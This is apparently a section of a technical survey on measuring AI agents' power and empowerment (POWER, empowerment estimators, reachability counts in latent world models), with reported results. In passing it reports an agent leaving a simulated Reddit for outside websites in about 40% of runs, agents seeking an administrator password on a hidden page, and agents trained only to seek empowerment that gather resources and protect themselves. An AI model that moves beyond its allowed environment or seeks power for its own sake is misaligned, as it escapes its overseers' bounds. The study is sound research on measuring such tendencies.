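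Extra actions that only mix existing options do not make the measures disagree. Turner proves that two states have the same POWER at every discount factor if the useful next moves from each lead to the same lotteries. For example, if we added a third door to B that led to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, POWER, empowerment, the room count and goal attainment would all stay the same, because the agent could already choose between the other two doors at random.

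The measures can also agree when there is noise. Suppose the two doors in B also reached their own rooms with probability 0.84 and otherwise led to the other room. POWER in B would fall to 0.613, empowerment to 0.366 bits and goal attainment to 0.497 bits. All three would then rank C above B, as the room count already does. The measures originally disagreed because B had fewer options but C had less reliable ones.

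The rooms must also be equally distinct under the goals. If rooms 1 and 3 always had the same reward, A would have a POWER of 0.667, the same as B, because A's third door would add nothing useful. POWER in C would fall to 0.627, below B. Empowerment would still be 1.585 bits in A and 1 bit in B, and the room counts wouldn't change. POWER and empowerment would then rank B and C in the same order, but only empowerment would rank A above B.

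Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared their measures in small random worlds rather than hand-designed examples. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of states that two scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Between empowerment and their floor on goal revelation, τ averaged 0.58, so the two ranked about 79% of pairs the same way. In these worlds, the floor ranks states exactly as goal attainment with ζ = 1 does, so empowerment and goal attainment ranked about one pair in five in opposite ways.

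Agreement was higher when each action concentrated its probability on fewer outcomes. The τ between revelation and the floor was 0.72 in those worlds, 0.62 in the standard worlds and 0.57 in worlds where actions spread their probability more evenly. Agreement was also higher in smaller worlds, where τ was 0.69 with three outcomes and four actions, compared with 0.56 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

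## How is empowerment estimated in a learned latent space?

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires the probability that each sequence of actions leads to each state. An agent that works from camera images or text doesn't have these probabilities. An experimenter can't estimate them by counting outcomes, because two images or descriptions of the same state are almost never identical.

Suppose an agent in a locked room tries five actions once each. None changes anything, but the agent receives five differently worded descriptions of the room. A counting method treats these as five states, each following a different action, so it estimates empowerment at log₂5 ≈ 2.3 bits when the true value is zero. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested the effect of wording by having a language model rephrase the states of two text games. Counting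 then had a typical error of 0.302 bits in a gridworld and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 bits for their learned estimator.

In a good latent space, different descriptions of the same state have nearby vectors, so an estimator can pool the agent's experience across those descriptions. It still has to solve two problems set out in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The first is to estimate how closely outcomes depend on behavior, and the second is to find the behavior that makes them depend on it most. Measuring effective empowerment requires solving only the first problem, while measuring potential empowerment requires solving both.

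### Guessing the action from the outcome

If we can tell from an outcome which action the agent took, the action must have had a distinctive effect. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, turns this idea into an estimate by writing mutual information as a reduction in uncertainty about the action:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

Here s is the current state and S′ is the next one. The policy's own action probabilities, π(a | s), give the first entropy. The second depends on the true probability of each action given the outcome, which nobody knows, so we train a model q to guess it. The estimate is then the average of

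log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s).

The estimate falls short of the true mutual information by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's predicted ones. KL divergence is never negative, so the estimate is a lower bound on the policy's effective empowerment, and therefore also on potential empowerment, which is at least as large. It equals potential empowerment only if the predicted probabilities match the true ones and the policy maximizes mutual information.

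Suppose an agent picks one of four reliable doors at random. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the door the agent chose, the estimate is log₂(0.9/0.25) = 1.85 bits, slightly below the true value of 2 bits. If it assigns 1/4 to every door, the estimate is zero. A badly trained model that assigns only 0.05 to the chosen door gives an estimate of −2.3 bits. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that the model predicts the door poorly.

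We could instead train a model to predict the outcome from the action, but Belikov explains why this is usually harder. From the center of a grid, an agent can move to four cells, but each move results from only one action. A simple model that predicts a single most likely outcome would place the agent between the four cells, where it never goes. Kobayashi (2026) nevertheless takes this approach in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*. The estimate compares a prediction that uses the agent's action with one that ignores it, and the formula is exact only for a single step. Errors in the first prediction lower the estimate and errors in the second raise it, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

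Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende brought the guessing approach to deep learning in 2015, with a method now known as VIM. As Ji and colleagues describe it, one network guesses the agent's whole action sequence from the starting and final states. A second network learns to choose sequences that the first can identify. Ideally, it would give each sequence a a probability proportional to

exp(E[log q(a | s₀, s_H)]),

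where s₀ is the starting state, s_H is the state H steps later, and the average is over the outcomes the sequence can have. If q is exact, this is the same update that Blahut–Arimoto performs.

To turn these quantities into probabilities, we would have to add them up over every possible sequence, which takes too long. VIM therefore trains a network to approximate the logarithm of the total and uses the network's output as its estimate of potential empowerment. The exact total would give a lower bound, but the network's approximation can be too high. VIM assumes that the agent chooses its actions in advance, as in the original definition of empowerment.

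The typical failure is instability. Ji and colleagues wrote their own version of VIM, since no public code existed, and tested it on a pendulum and on a ball in a box. It failed to identify the upright position or the center of the box as the state with the most empowerment. In larger simulations, its estimates were very large at the start of training and then fluctuated. They attribute this to the interaction between the two networks, in which errors in the guesses distort the choice of sequences, which then harms the data the agent collects next.

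### Picking the outcome from a lineup

A contrastive estimator learns an easier task. Given what the agent did, it has to pick the actual outcome from K candidates, the rest of which come from other parts of the data. It learns a score f(x, y) for how well an outcome y fits a behavior x, and the resulting bound, known as InfoNCE, is

I(X; Y) ≥ E[log₂(e^f(x, y) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^f(x, yⱼ)))].

The sum runs over all K candidates, including the correct one, so the fraction can't exceed K and the bound can't exceed log₂K. With eight candidates, an agent that has 10 bits of influence would score at most 3 bits. Raising this limit by one bit requires twice as many candidates.

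Song and colleagues built their estimator, EELMA, on this method to measure effective empowerment in language-model agents. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into a vector, which another network compresses to 32 numbers. EELMA then learns two scores for a randomly chosen later observation o*. One uses the current observation o and the action a, and the other uses o alone. The estimate is the average of

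f(o, a, o*) − f(o, o*).

With perfect training, the first score would be the logarithm of how much more likely o* becomes once we know o and a, and the second would be the same for o alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the action's contribution. In practice, each score also contains an error. Song and colleagues note that these errors disappear with unlimited candidates and perfect training, but can otherwise bias the estimate. Each score comes from maximizing a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low, so EELMA is not a bound.

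Song and colleagues checked EELMA on a five-by-five grid with boxes and on a four-disk Tower of Hanoi, where they could also estimate empowerment by counting transitions between the games' underlying states. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's values and the count-based values was 0.80 to 0.94. EELMA gave low values to an agent shut in by fixed boxes, higher values when there was a way out, and the highest when the agent could push the boxes aside. This is good evidence that EELMA ranks states correctly in small worlds, where the agents visited each state often enough for a reliable count.

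The estimates also depend heavily on the agent. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Potential empowerment, the most possible in each game, stayed the same because the games had not changed. Song and colleagues computed this maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As they added boxes or disks, the agents achieved a smaller share of it and earned lower rewards.

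In one experiment on a simulated shopping site, agents had to find an administrator's password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's estimate averaged 0.154 bits for typing a correct password and −0.112 bits for typing a wrong one. The estimate rose when the agent gained access, as a measure of power should. But the average information carried by an action can't be negative, so the estimate for wrong passwords was off by at least 0.112 bits, which is large compared with the 0.266-bit gap between correct and wrong passwords.

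A high empowerment score can also reflect useless variety. In a customer-service test on which every model failed almost all the tasks, smaller models scored higher because they invented many kinds of invalid commands and received many kinds of error message. In another test, one model left the simulated copy of Reddit for outside websites in about 40% of runs, which raised its score but didn't help with the task. Song and colleagues describe both as cases where empowerment failed to indicate capability. The two cases differ as measurements of influence, because the model that left the simulation had more places to go, whereas the invalid commands changed only the error messages.

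### Training agents to seek empowerment

Song and colleagues measured agents that already existed. Ji and colleagues used an estimator as a reward, to see what an agent does when gaining empowerment is its only aim. Their method, called SEE, trains two policies together. One moves the agent to a promising state, and the other carries out skills from there. Each episode works as follows:

1. The first policy acts for 100 steps and stops in some state s₀.
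2. The method draws a random skill z, and the second policy follows it for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns, by the contrastive method, to identify the skill from s₀ and a later state.
4. The second policy earns a reward for reaching states that make its skill easy to identify.
5. The expected reward from a state, averaged over eight random skills, is the estimate of empowerment there. The first policy earns this estimate as its reward.

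In effect, the first policy seeks the empowerment that the second measures. The reward in step 4 is log q(z | s₀, s₊) − log p(z), where s₊ is the later state and p(z) is the probability of drawing the skill. This is the earlier guessing formula with a skill in place of an action. If the method predicts the expected reward accurately, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the effective empowerment of the skills, and hence on potential empowerment. The skills can react to what happens, unlike the action sequences in VIM.

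The main test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. A player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights monsters, and the game records 22 achievements. The agents received no reward for these. Ji and colleagues trained five agents with SEE and tested each in 128 new worlds. After a billion training steps, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without game rewards. The researchers did not run VIM or any other empowerment estimator in this game, so we can't conclude from this test that SEE estimates empowerment better than those methods.

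The first policy learned to collect materials such as wood and saplings, and the estimate rose as it did so. In one episode, it gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within its 100 steps. From that state, different skills made a pickaxe, collected stone, built a furnace, planted a sapling or defeated an enemy.

The agents learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, because a dead agent has no empowerment. Agents rewarded only for surviving learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

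Early in training, agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues call these structures houses. They show selected examples of construction from all five agents but don't report how often the agents built shelters or how much longer the agents lived as a result.

The evidence about resources is weaker than it looks, because the classifier received only the agent's inventory. An agent can't have much control over its inventory without gathering things, so this setup already favored gathering. Ji and colleagues chose it to avoid rewarding control over health or hunger, since an agent can control its health by getting hurt. Survival is better evidence of instrumental behavior, because the agents learned to protect themselves even though the classifier had no information about their health.

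Ji and colleagues left out part of the reward formula at the start of training because it discourages exploration, then phased it in. Agents trained without it throughout performed best in the game, unlocking more than nine achievements, but their estimates were not valid measurements because they were no longer lower bounds on empowerment. Agents trained with the full formula throughout unlocked far fewer achievements.

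SEE was also compared with VIM and LatentGCE in three simulations with continuous movement. With SEE, an ant-shaped robot learned to walk to the center of an arena. When empowerment covered only the position of a ball, the robot went to the ball instead, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions. A robot gripper moved close to some blocks and stayed there. With VIM, the ant hardly moved, and with LatentGCE, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where it had less control over the ball. In all three simulations, SEE's estimate rose while the first policy acted and fell as a skill used up the options, which is the curve Harris proposed looking for.

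High estimates did not always mean good behavior. With a more flexible classifier, the ant's estimated empowerment rose, but the ant explored less and ended farther from the center. The classifier had learned to identify skills from tiny differences in position, which can carry unlimited information in a continuous space. Ji and colleagues reduced this problem by adding noise to the states and requiring skills to move the agent in consistent directions through the latent space.

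The lower bound is also less reliable in these simulations. It requires the skill to be chosen independently of the starting state. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues ensured this by copying a game state and running fresh skills from the copy. For the continuous tasks, they usually trained the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere in a run. By the middle of a run, an agent's position already reflects the skill it has been following, so the skill and the starting state are not independent.

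### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

An experimenter may have only recordings of an agent and be unable to try new skills. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate potential empowerment from such recordings, even if the policy that produced them is unknown. They invent 50 skills and learn where each one would lead.

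This is possible because a long trip is made of single steps. If pᶻ(s₊ | s, a) is the probability that an agent ends up in s₊ after taking action a in state s and then following skill z, then

pᶻ(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ)·1[s₊ = s] + γE[pᶻ(s₊ | s′)].

The first term is the chance that the run stops immediately, and the second covers what happens from the next state s′. Each recorded step provides one s, a and s′, so a network can learn where a skill leads by fitting this equation, even if no recording contains the whole skill.

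The network represents each skill's possible futures as a spherical Gaussian distribution in a 256-dimensional latent space. The distributions all have the same width and differ only in their centers. At each training step, the method improves its predictions of where the skills lead and adjusts the skills to move these centers apart. It also penalizes skills for choosing actions unlike those in the recordings, because its predictions are unreliable for such actions.

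To score a state, the method draws points from every skill's cloud. With K skills, the estimate is the average over skills z and points ψ of

log[V_z(ψ | s) / ((1/K) Σ V_z′(ψ | s))],

where V_z(ψ | s) is the density of skill z's cloud at point ψ and the sum runs over all K skills. If the clouds coincide, the ratio is always 1 and the estimate is zero. With just two skills, the estimate is about 0.5 bits when the centers are two standard deviations apart and 0.9 bits when they are four apart. With 50 skills, it can't exceed log₂50, or 5.6 bits.

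With perfect predictions, this estimate would equal the effective empowerment of the learned skills, which is a lower bound on potential empowerment. But if the model places the predicted clouds too far apart, the estimate can exceed the true value, so in practice it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on recordings from simulated robots:

- **Maze:** For an ant-shaped robot, empowerment was highest at the two corridor junctions and lower in corners and dead ends. In a maze with teleporters, it dropped sharply at each entrance, because the agent couldn't control where it would come out.
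- **Ball:** Empowerment rose as the ant approached a ball, fell when the ant kicked it away, and rose again when the ant caught up with it.
- **Cube:** Empowerment rose as a robot arm grasped a cube and fell while the arm carried it. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper had to stay closed to keep hold of the cube, which left the arm fewer options. Empowerment rose again as the arm lowered and released it.

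The cube result differs from what a resource tally would show, since a tally would count the cube while the arm was holding it.

They adapted four other estimators to recorded data. One, which creates its own skill labels, gave almost every state its maximum score, log₂15 or 3.9 bits. Another used a bound with no maximum, and its values grew almost without limit. A contrastive method adapted from EELMA picked out broad trends but was noisy, and a variant that compared only eight candidates failed to produce a useful map. Three of the four measure how much the single recorded actions influenced the future, rather than how much the best skills could influence it, so part of the disagreement may come from measuring different quantities rather than from errors.

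The new method's accuracy is also uncertain. Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because nobody can compute the true values over all policies in these continuous worlds. The maps match what most people would expect, but that is weak evidence that the differences between states are the right size. A small grid with known values would have allowed a numerical check. A later experiment, which gave learning agents a bonus for reaching states with high estimates, provides some indirect evidence. The bonus helped in five of nine combinations of task and recordings and did no harm in the others.

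The most serious failure came from the penalty on unfamiliar actions. One set of recordings near the ball mostly showed the ant dribbling. With a penalty weight of 0.001, estimated empowerment peaked at the ball, as expected, but with a weight of 0.01 it dropped there, because every skill copied the dribbling and the method could no longer tell the skills apart. Garg and colleagues found that the weight had to be within roughly a tenfold range to give good estimates. An experimenter who doesn't already know where the peak should be could conclude that the ant has little power in a place where the recordings just lack variety.

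They also added random noise to the agent's actions, as researchers usually do in continuous spaces. More noise should lower empowerment, but the estimates hardly changed when they varied the noise by a factor of 1,000. This suggests that the fixed width of the clouds, rather than the noise, determined how far apart two futures had to be to count as different.

### A linear approximation

We can avoid training skills or a guessing model if small changes in the agent's actions have roughly proportional effects. LatentGCE, an alternative to SEE, learns a latent space in which this holds. It then uses a formula to calculate the potential empowerment of action sequences, given a limit on the size of the actions. The result is exact for the learned model but is not a bound on empowerment in the real world. In Ji and colleagues' tests, LatentGCE found the best states for the pendulum and the ball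 in a box, but it performed poorly in the larger simulations.

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, apply a similar approximation to world models that have already finished training. These models predict how camera images will change, and a planner uses them to choose actions. Near a sequence of actions recorded from an expert, Wu and colleagues assume that

z(a + δ) = z(a) + Gδ + ε,

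where z is the final latent vector, a is the expert's sequence, δ is a small change to it, G converts that change into a movement in latent space, and ε is random error. If the changes and errors both follow bell curves, the mutual information is

m = ½ log det(I + E⁻¹S).

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, S describes the spread in the final vectors caused by changes in action, and E describes the spread of the errors. In one dimension, m is ½ log₂(1 + S/E) bits. If actions produce 15 times as much variance as the errors, the agent has ½ log₂16 = 2 bits of influence.

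Wu and colleagues estimate S by taking 32 moments from expert recordings and running 64 altered versions of the expert's actions through the model at each one. For E, they measure the model's errors over one step and scale them up to match its total error over the full horizon. This assumes that the errors point in the same directions at both horizons. They did not check this and acknowledge that their experiments could not detect the bias that would result if the assumption were wrong.

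The result, called latent empowerment, is not quite potential empowerment, because the changes in action come from the recordings rather than from a search for the most informative ones. It is closer to the effective empowerment of small variations on what the expert did. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because leaving out better actions makes it too low, while the formula can make it too high when the final vectors don't follow a bell curve.

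The noise in this calculation is the model's prediction error, not randomness in the world. Further training that reduces this error therefore raises the score, even though the agent can do nothing new. The score partly measures the model's accuracy. This suits Wu and colleagues, who wanted to know which models make good planners.

Across models saved at different stages of training, planning success rose with latent empowerment, measured in nats (natural units of information), up to a certain level. Beyond that level, the relationship was much weaker. The tasks were PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into place), Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target) and Two-Room (moving between two rooms).

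| Task | Level (nats) | Correlation with success below it | Correlation above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 129 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Reacher | 65 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Two-Room | 59 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

A planner needs enough control to finish its task, and additional control helps much less. This differs from diminishing returns in POWER. All the models for a task planned in the same world, so the agents' true options did not vary. The experiment tests whether latent empowerment can rank models, but not whether it would rank a junction above a dead end.

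The levels also show that a score from one task can't be compared directly with a score from another. At 65 nats, a Reacher model has all the influence it needs, while a PushT model has only half. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues limit how much latent empowerment can count and combine it with two other factors:

VIScore = veracity × influence × sobriety.

- **Veracity** measures whether the model's predictions are accurate enough for the task. It equals erf(d/(2√2σ)), where d is the error the task allows, σ is the typical prediction error and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. If the typical error is half the allowed error, veracity is 0.68.
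- **Influence** is m/82, up to a maximum of 1, with m in nats.
- **Sobriety** tests whether the planner can exploit the model's mistakes. At 64 moments in the recordings, the goal is the state that the expert actually reached. A small search then looks for actions that, according to the model, would end closer to that state than the expert's actions did. Sobriety is the share of moments at which it finds none.

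A model with a veracity of 0.68, 41 nats of latent empowerment (a factor of 0.5) and a sobriety of 0.75 would score 0.68 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.26. Because the factors multiply, a model has to do reasonably well on all three to get a high score.

The next table shows rank correlations with planning success. Wu and colleagues pooled models from different tasks for every row except the last, which uses a task they had not considered when designing the score.

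| Models tested | Latent empowerment | VIScore |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to design the score | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| New training runs on the same tasks | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Four other training methods | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| A new maze task | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Within a single task, latent empowerment alone did about as well as VIScore, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.86. The other factors mattered mainly when the pool included several tasks. EELMA had a similar problem. Its correlation with reward was 0.83 to 0.94 within three types of website, but only 0.39 when Song and colleagues pooled four types. In the new maze, latent empowerment was typically about 20 nats, far below the limit of 82, so it still distinguished between models.

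Both scores failed on a fourth task, in which a robot arm had to pick up a cube. Latent empowerment was typically 236 nats, so influence was 1 for every model, and neither score correlated positively with success. Wu and colleagues point out that success there depends on whether the gripper closes on the cube. That is a sudden change, which a measure built from small changes in action can miss entirely.

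## How are the other measures computed in a learned latent space?

Reachable states are hard to count in a latent space because the encoder (the network that compresses the images) gives slightly different vectors to different images of the same state. An experimenter therefore can't tell whether two states are the same by comparing their entries, as they could on a listed grid. If we count distinct vectors, 1,000 simulated runs produce about 1,000 "reachable states", whether the agent starts at a junction or in a dead end. Attainable utility is also harder to compute, because its reward functions must be defined on vectors. A resource tally needs a way to find the key among hundreds of unlabeled numbers.

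### When are two vectors the same state?

We could sort the vectors into clusters and count the clusters the agent can reach. The k-means algorithm, for example, places k centers and assigns each vector to the nearest one. The experimenter chooses k in advance, and the count can't exceed it. Clusters can also mix very different states. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (2025) reports a test with 20 clusters in which frames from such states ended up in the same cluster when the latent space was badly organized. With clusters like these, we could count two rooms as one.

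Another approach is to cover the reachable vectors with balls of a fixed radius and count the balls. The count depends on the scale of the latent space, which is arbitrary. Suppose an encoder puts three states at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and we use balls of radius 0.6 centered on the points. Each ball contains only its own center, so we need three. Retraining the model could give an encoder that works equally well but makes every vector half as long. The points would then be at 0, 0.5 and 1. A single ball centered on 0.5 would cover them all, so the count would fall from three to one although the world is the same.

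We can fix this by setting the radius in a unit that shrinks along with the vectors. Wu and colleagues derived such a unit for VIScore, their score for world models, from each task's tolerance for error. In Two-Room, for instance, an agent succeeds if it stops within 16 pixels of the goal. They took pairs of recorded frames one to five frames apart, kept the pairs in which the physical change was within 20% of the tolerance, and used the median latent distance between paired frames as the unit. If that distance is 0.6 in the original latent space, it is 0.3 after the vectors shrink by half, so we need three balls in both cases.

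The model's prediction error can also serve as the unit. If the typical error is σ, we might treat two vectors as different states only when they are more than 2σ apart. This count doesn't change with scale either, but like latent empowerment, it rises as the model becomes more accurate. A task tolerance avoids that problem, but the experimenter has to decide which physical differences matter. A tolerance for position alone may count states with and without the key as the same.

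### How many samples does a count need?

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, give a sample size for a count of this kind. They wanted to know which outputs a user can get from a language or image model, so they measured one property of each output, such as its length or formality, and divided the range of that property into N bins. They ignored any bin that random inputs hit with probability below p. To find all the other bins with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

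m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p))

samples. With 100 bins, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 757.

The number is small because Cheng and colleagues count values of a single property. LeWorldModel, a compact world model that several recent experiments use, has latent vectors of 192 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in two would give 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, bins. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this exponential growth with dimension in the worst case. The number of independent samples needed to recover a reachable set in n dimensions to within a distance r grows as (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where T is the horizon and L limits how fast neighboring trajectories can separate. Halving r takes 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. An experimenter can keep the problem manageable by first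 extracting a few quantities of interest, such as position and holdings, and counting states by those alone.

Random sampling also misses places that an agent can reach but is unlikely to find by chance. Suppose the agent has five actions to choose from at each step, and only one sequence of ten actions leads to the side room. Random actions get there about once in 9.8 million attempts, so any practical threshold p would discard the room. An agent that knows the way gets there every time, and POWER fully counts that ability.

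The number of distinct states counted can depend as much on the data collector as on the environment. *StateCraft* (2026), which studies a world model of a computer interface, reports an average of 37.1 distinct states per trajectory with "grounded" data collection and an estimated 9.3 with "blind" collection. Within 300 actions, 18.3% of grounded trajectories and no blind ones got five levels deep. The paper warns that such counts do not establish coverage of every reachable state.

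We can roughly estimate how many states a count has missed using the number seen exactly once, f₁, and the number seen exactly twice, f₂. An estimator that ecologists use to count species adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the observed count. If we have seen 100 states, 40 of them once and 20 twice, the estimate is 140. This is best treated as a minimum, because it can't account for a part of the environment that the agent never entered.

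### Can the agent get there?

Planners that use latent world models often choose the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal in latent space. This works only if latent distance increases with the effort needed to reach the goal. Singh (2026) checked this in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, using LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a doorway.

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
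|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As true distance grows beyond about 80 units, latent distance hardly changes, and at the longest distances it falls. A planner that uses latent distance as its score can therefore move away from its goal while its score improves. This planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The latent vectors still contained the agent's position, which Singh could recover almost perfectly with a linear formula.

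*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the shape of the latent space. It suggests that the vectors lie near a curved surface, so a straight line between two of them can pass through regions that correspond to no real state. For one goal in TwoRoom, the paper compares latent distance with shortest-path length from every position. The rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal and −0.17 overall. This matters less for deciding whether two vectors represent the same state, which requires only short distances, than for deciding whether the agent can get from one state to the other.

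Their remedy is to connect each training vector to its nearest neighbors and measure the shortest route through the resulting network. For the most distant goals in TwoRoom, this raised success from 27% to 95% without retraining. However, the network connects vectors that are close together even if the agent cannot move between them. If a locked door looks much like an open one, the network may contain a route through the locked door, which would make a count of reachable states too high.

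A temporal distance instead estimates how long it takes to get from one state to another. Singh trained a small network on pairs of recorded frames to predict the number of frames between them, and the planner then reached 98% of the goals 100 steps away. For pairs of positions equally far apart in space, the learned distance was 24% greater when the wall lay between them, while the squared latent distance was 4% smaller.

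In *Time-to-Goal*, Yu and Ye (2026) learn distances using only the order of events. They take three frames from a recording and train a network to put the first closer to the second than to the third. This raised average planning success across four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%. But the network learns only relative distances, and discounted reachability requires the number of steps, because it gives a state N steps away a weight of γᴺ. An experimenter would first have to calibrate the distances against trips of known length.

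Both of these learned distances are symmetric, meaning they are the same in each direction, which is a serious fault in a measure of power. An agent might break a vase in one step but be unable to mend it in any number of steps. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that no symmetric distance can exactly represent the number of steps between states when going there and coming back take different numbers of steps. If a symmetric distance put the broken vase one step from the intact one, it would also put the intact vase one step from the broken one, so the agent would seem to lose nothing by breaking it.

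*Progress-JEPA* (2026) avoids this symmetry by learning a directed distance from step counts in demonstrations, using only pairs of states in the order they occurred. Every such pair shows a trip the agent can make, so the training data contain no examples of impossible trips.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, use both positive and negative examples to train a classifier R(z, z′, h) that estimates whether an agent can get from z to z′ within h steps. A later frame from the same recording counts as reachable if it occurred within h steps. Later frames beyond h steps and frames from other recordings count as unreachable. In a task with a wall, training with this classifier raised planning success from 52.8% to 83.6%.

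Li and colleagues built the classifier for planning, but we could also use it to count. For a fixed list of target vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, a soft count of the reachable set is

Σ R(z, yᵢ, h).

This count will tend to be too low. If a recorded agent took 20 steps to reach a square 5 steps away, the classifier learns that the square cannot be reached within 10 steps. It may also learn that a square is unreachable because that square appears only in another recording. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only a proxy for true reachability.

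Goal-conditioned value functions can correct some of these errors. A network takes a state and a goal and learns the discounted probability of reaching the goal, using the same step-by-step update as value iteration. This update lets it combine the first half of one recording with the second half of another and find a route that no agent ever completed. Averaging its output over many goals gives a discounted count of reachable goals.

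Each goal has to be a region rather than a point because an agent in a continuous space has zero probability of hitting any particular state exactly, as Ji and colleagues note. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* already defines goals as sets of states, and its authors expected this simple form to make it easier to derive goals from learned latent representations.

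### Random goals on latent vectors

To estimate attainable utility or POWER, we need reward functions that assign a number to any latent vector. The simplest choice is R(z) = w·z, where w is a random vector of weights. Nearby vectors then get similar rewards, so an agent doesn't get credit for tiny differences in position.

If three states lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, a linear reward never makes the middle one strictly the best, so an agent gains nothing from being able to reach it. We can fix this by drawing a random target vector g and giving a reward that falls off with distance from g, at a rate set by the task tolerance. Coordinates that vary a lot also dominate a linear reward, so a key that changes only a few coordinates slightly will hardly affect the estimate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces this problem.

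A planner could then search the world model for the best actions, but it would need a new search for every reward function and starting state. Successor features avoid most of that work. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines them as the expected discounted sum of future features under a policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of its successor features.

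Suppose the two features are being at the exit and being near the crowbar. One policy has successor features (5, 1), and another has (2, 4). The table shows each policy's value for three reward functions.

| Weights on exit and crowbar | First policy | Second policy | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (½, ½) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

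The agent averages 4 if it chooses a policy after learning its goal and 3 if it has to commit beforehand, so its option value is 1. We needed no further planning to calculate this. The 4 is a lower bound on the true average attainable utility, because some third policy might do better.

Successor features can evaluate only rewards built from the chosen features. The successor measure removes this limit by recording how much discounted time a policy will spend in each state. The policy's value under any reward function is then the sum of each state's reward times the time spent there. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the successor measure as sufficient for all tasks at once.

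In a large world, nobody can store this quantity for every pair of states, so forward-backward representations compress it. A forward network F summarizes where the agent is going, and a backward network B summarizes how to get to each state. Their product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates the successor measure relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The vector z stands for a goal. We could estimate POWER from a trained model as follows:

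1. Draw a random reward function r and evaluate it on a batch of recorded states.
2. Average r(s)B(s) over the batch to get the goal vector z.
3. Compute F(s, a, z)·z for each action a in the state of interest, and keep the highest result.
4. Repeat this for many reward functions and take the mean.

If F counts time from the next step on, the estimate is the mean multiplied by 1 − γ. A thousand goals require a thousand short calculations, whereas Harris had to solve each goal separately.

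*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this method can in theory represent any reward function. In practice, the vectors are much shorter than the list of states and actions. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves that with such short vectors, some nonzero reward functions get a goal vector of zero, so the method predicts a value of zero whatever the agent could achieve. Those rewards can be any size, so the error can be arbitrarily large. POWER uses bounded rewards, which limits the error but doesn't remove it.

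The rewards we have used for POWER, drawn independently for each combination of state and action, are hard to represent with a goal vector. Suppose a world has 1,000 such combinations, all equally common in the data, and the vectors have 100 entries. The goal vector then retains on average only about a tenth of the variance in the rewards. The lost variance may have little effect on long-run value, but an experimenter would have to check this.

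Recorded data can also bias value estimates. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this bias can reduce a learned policy to imitating the recorded behavior, and proposes more expressive networks for F and B. An estimator with this bias would partly measure what the recorded agent did instead of what an agent could do.

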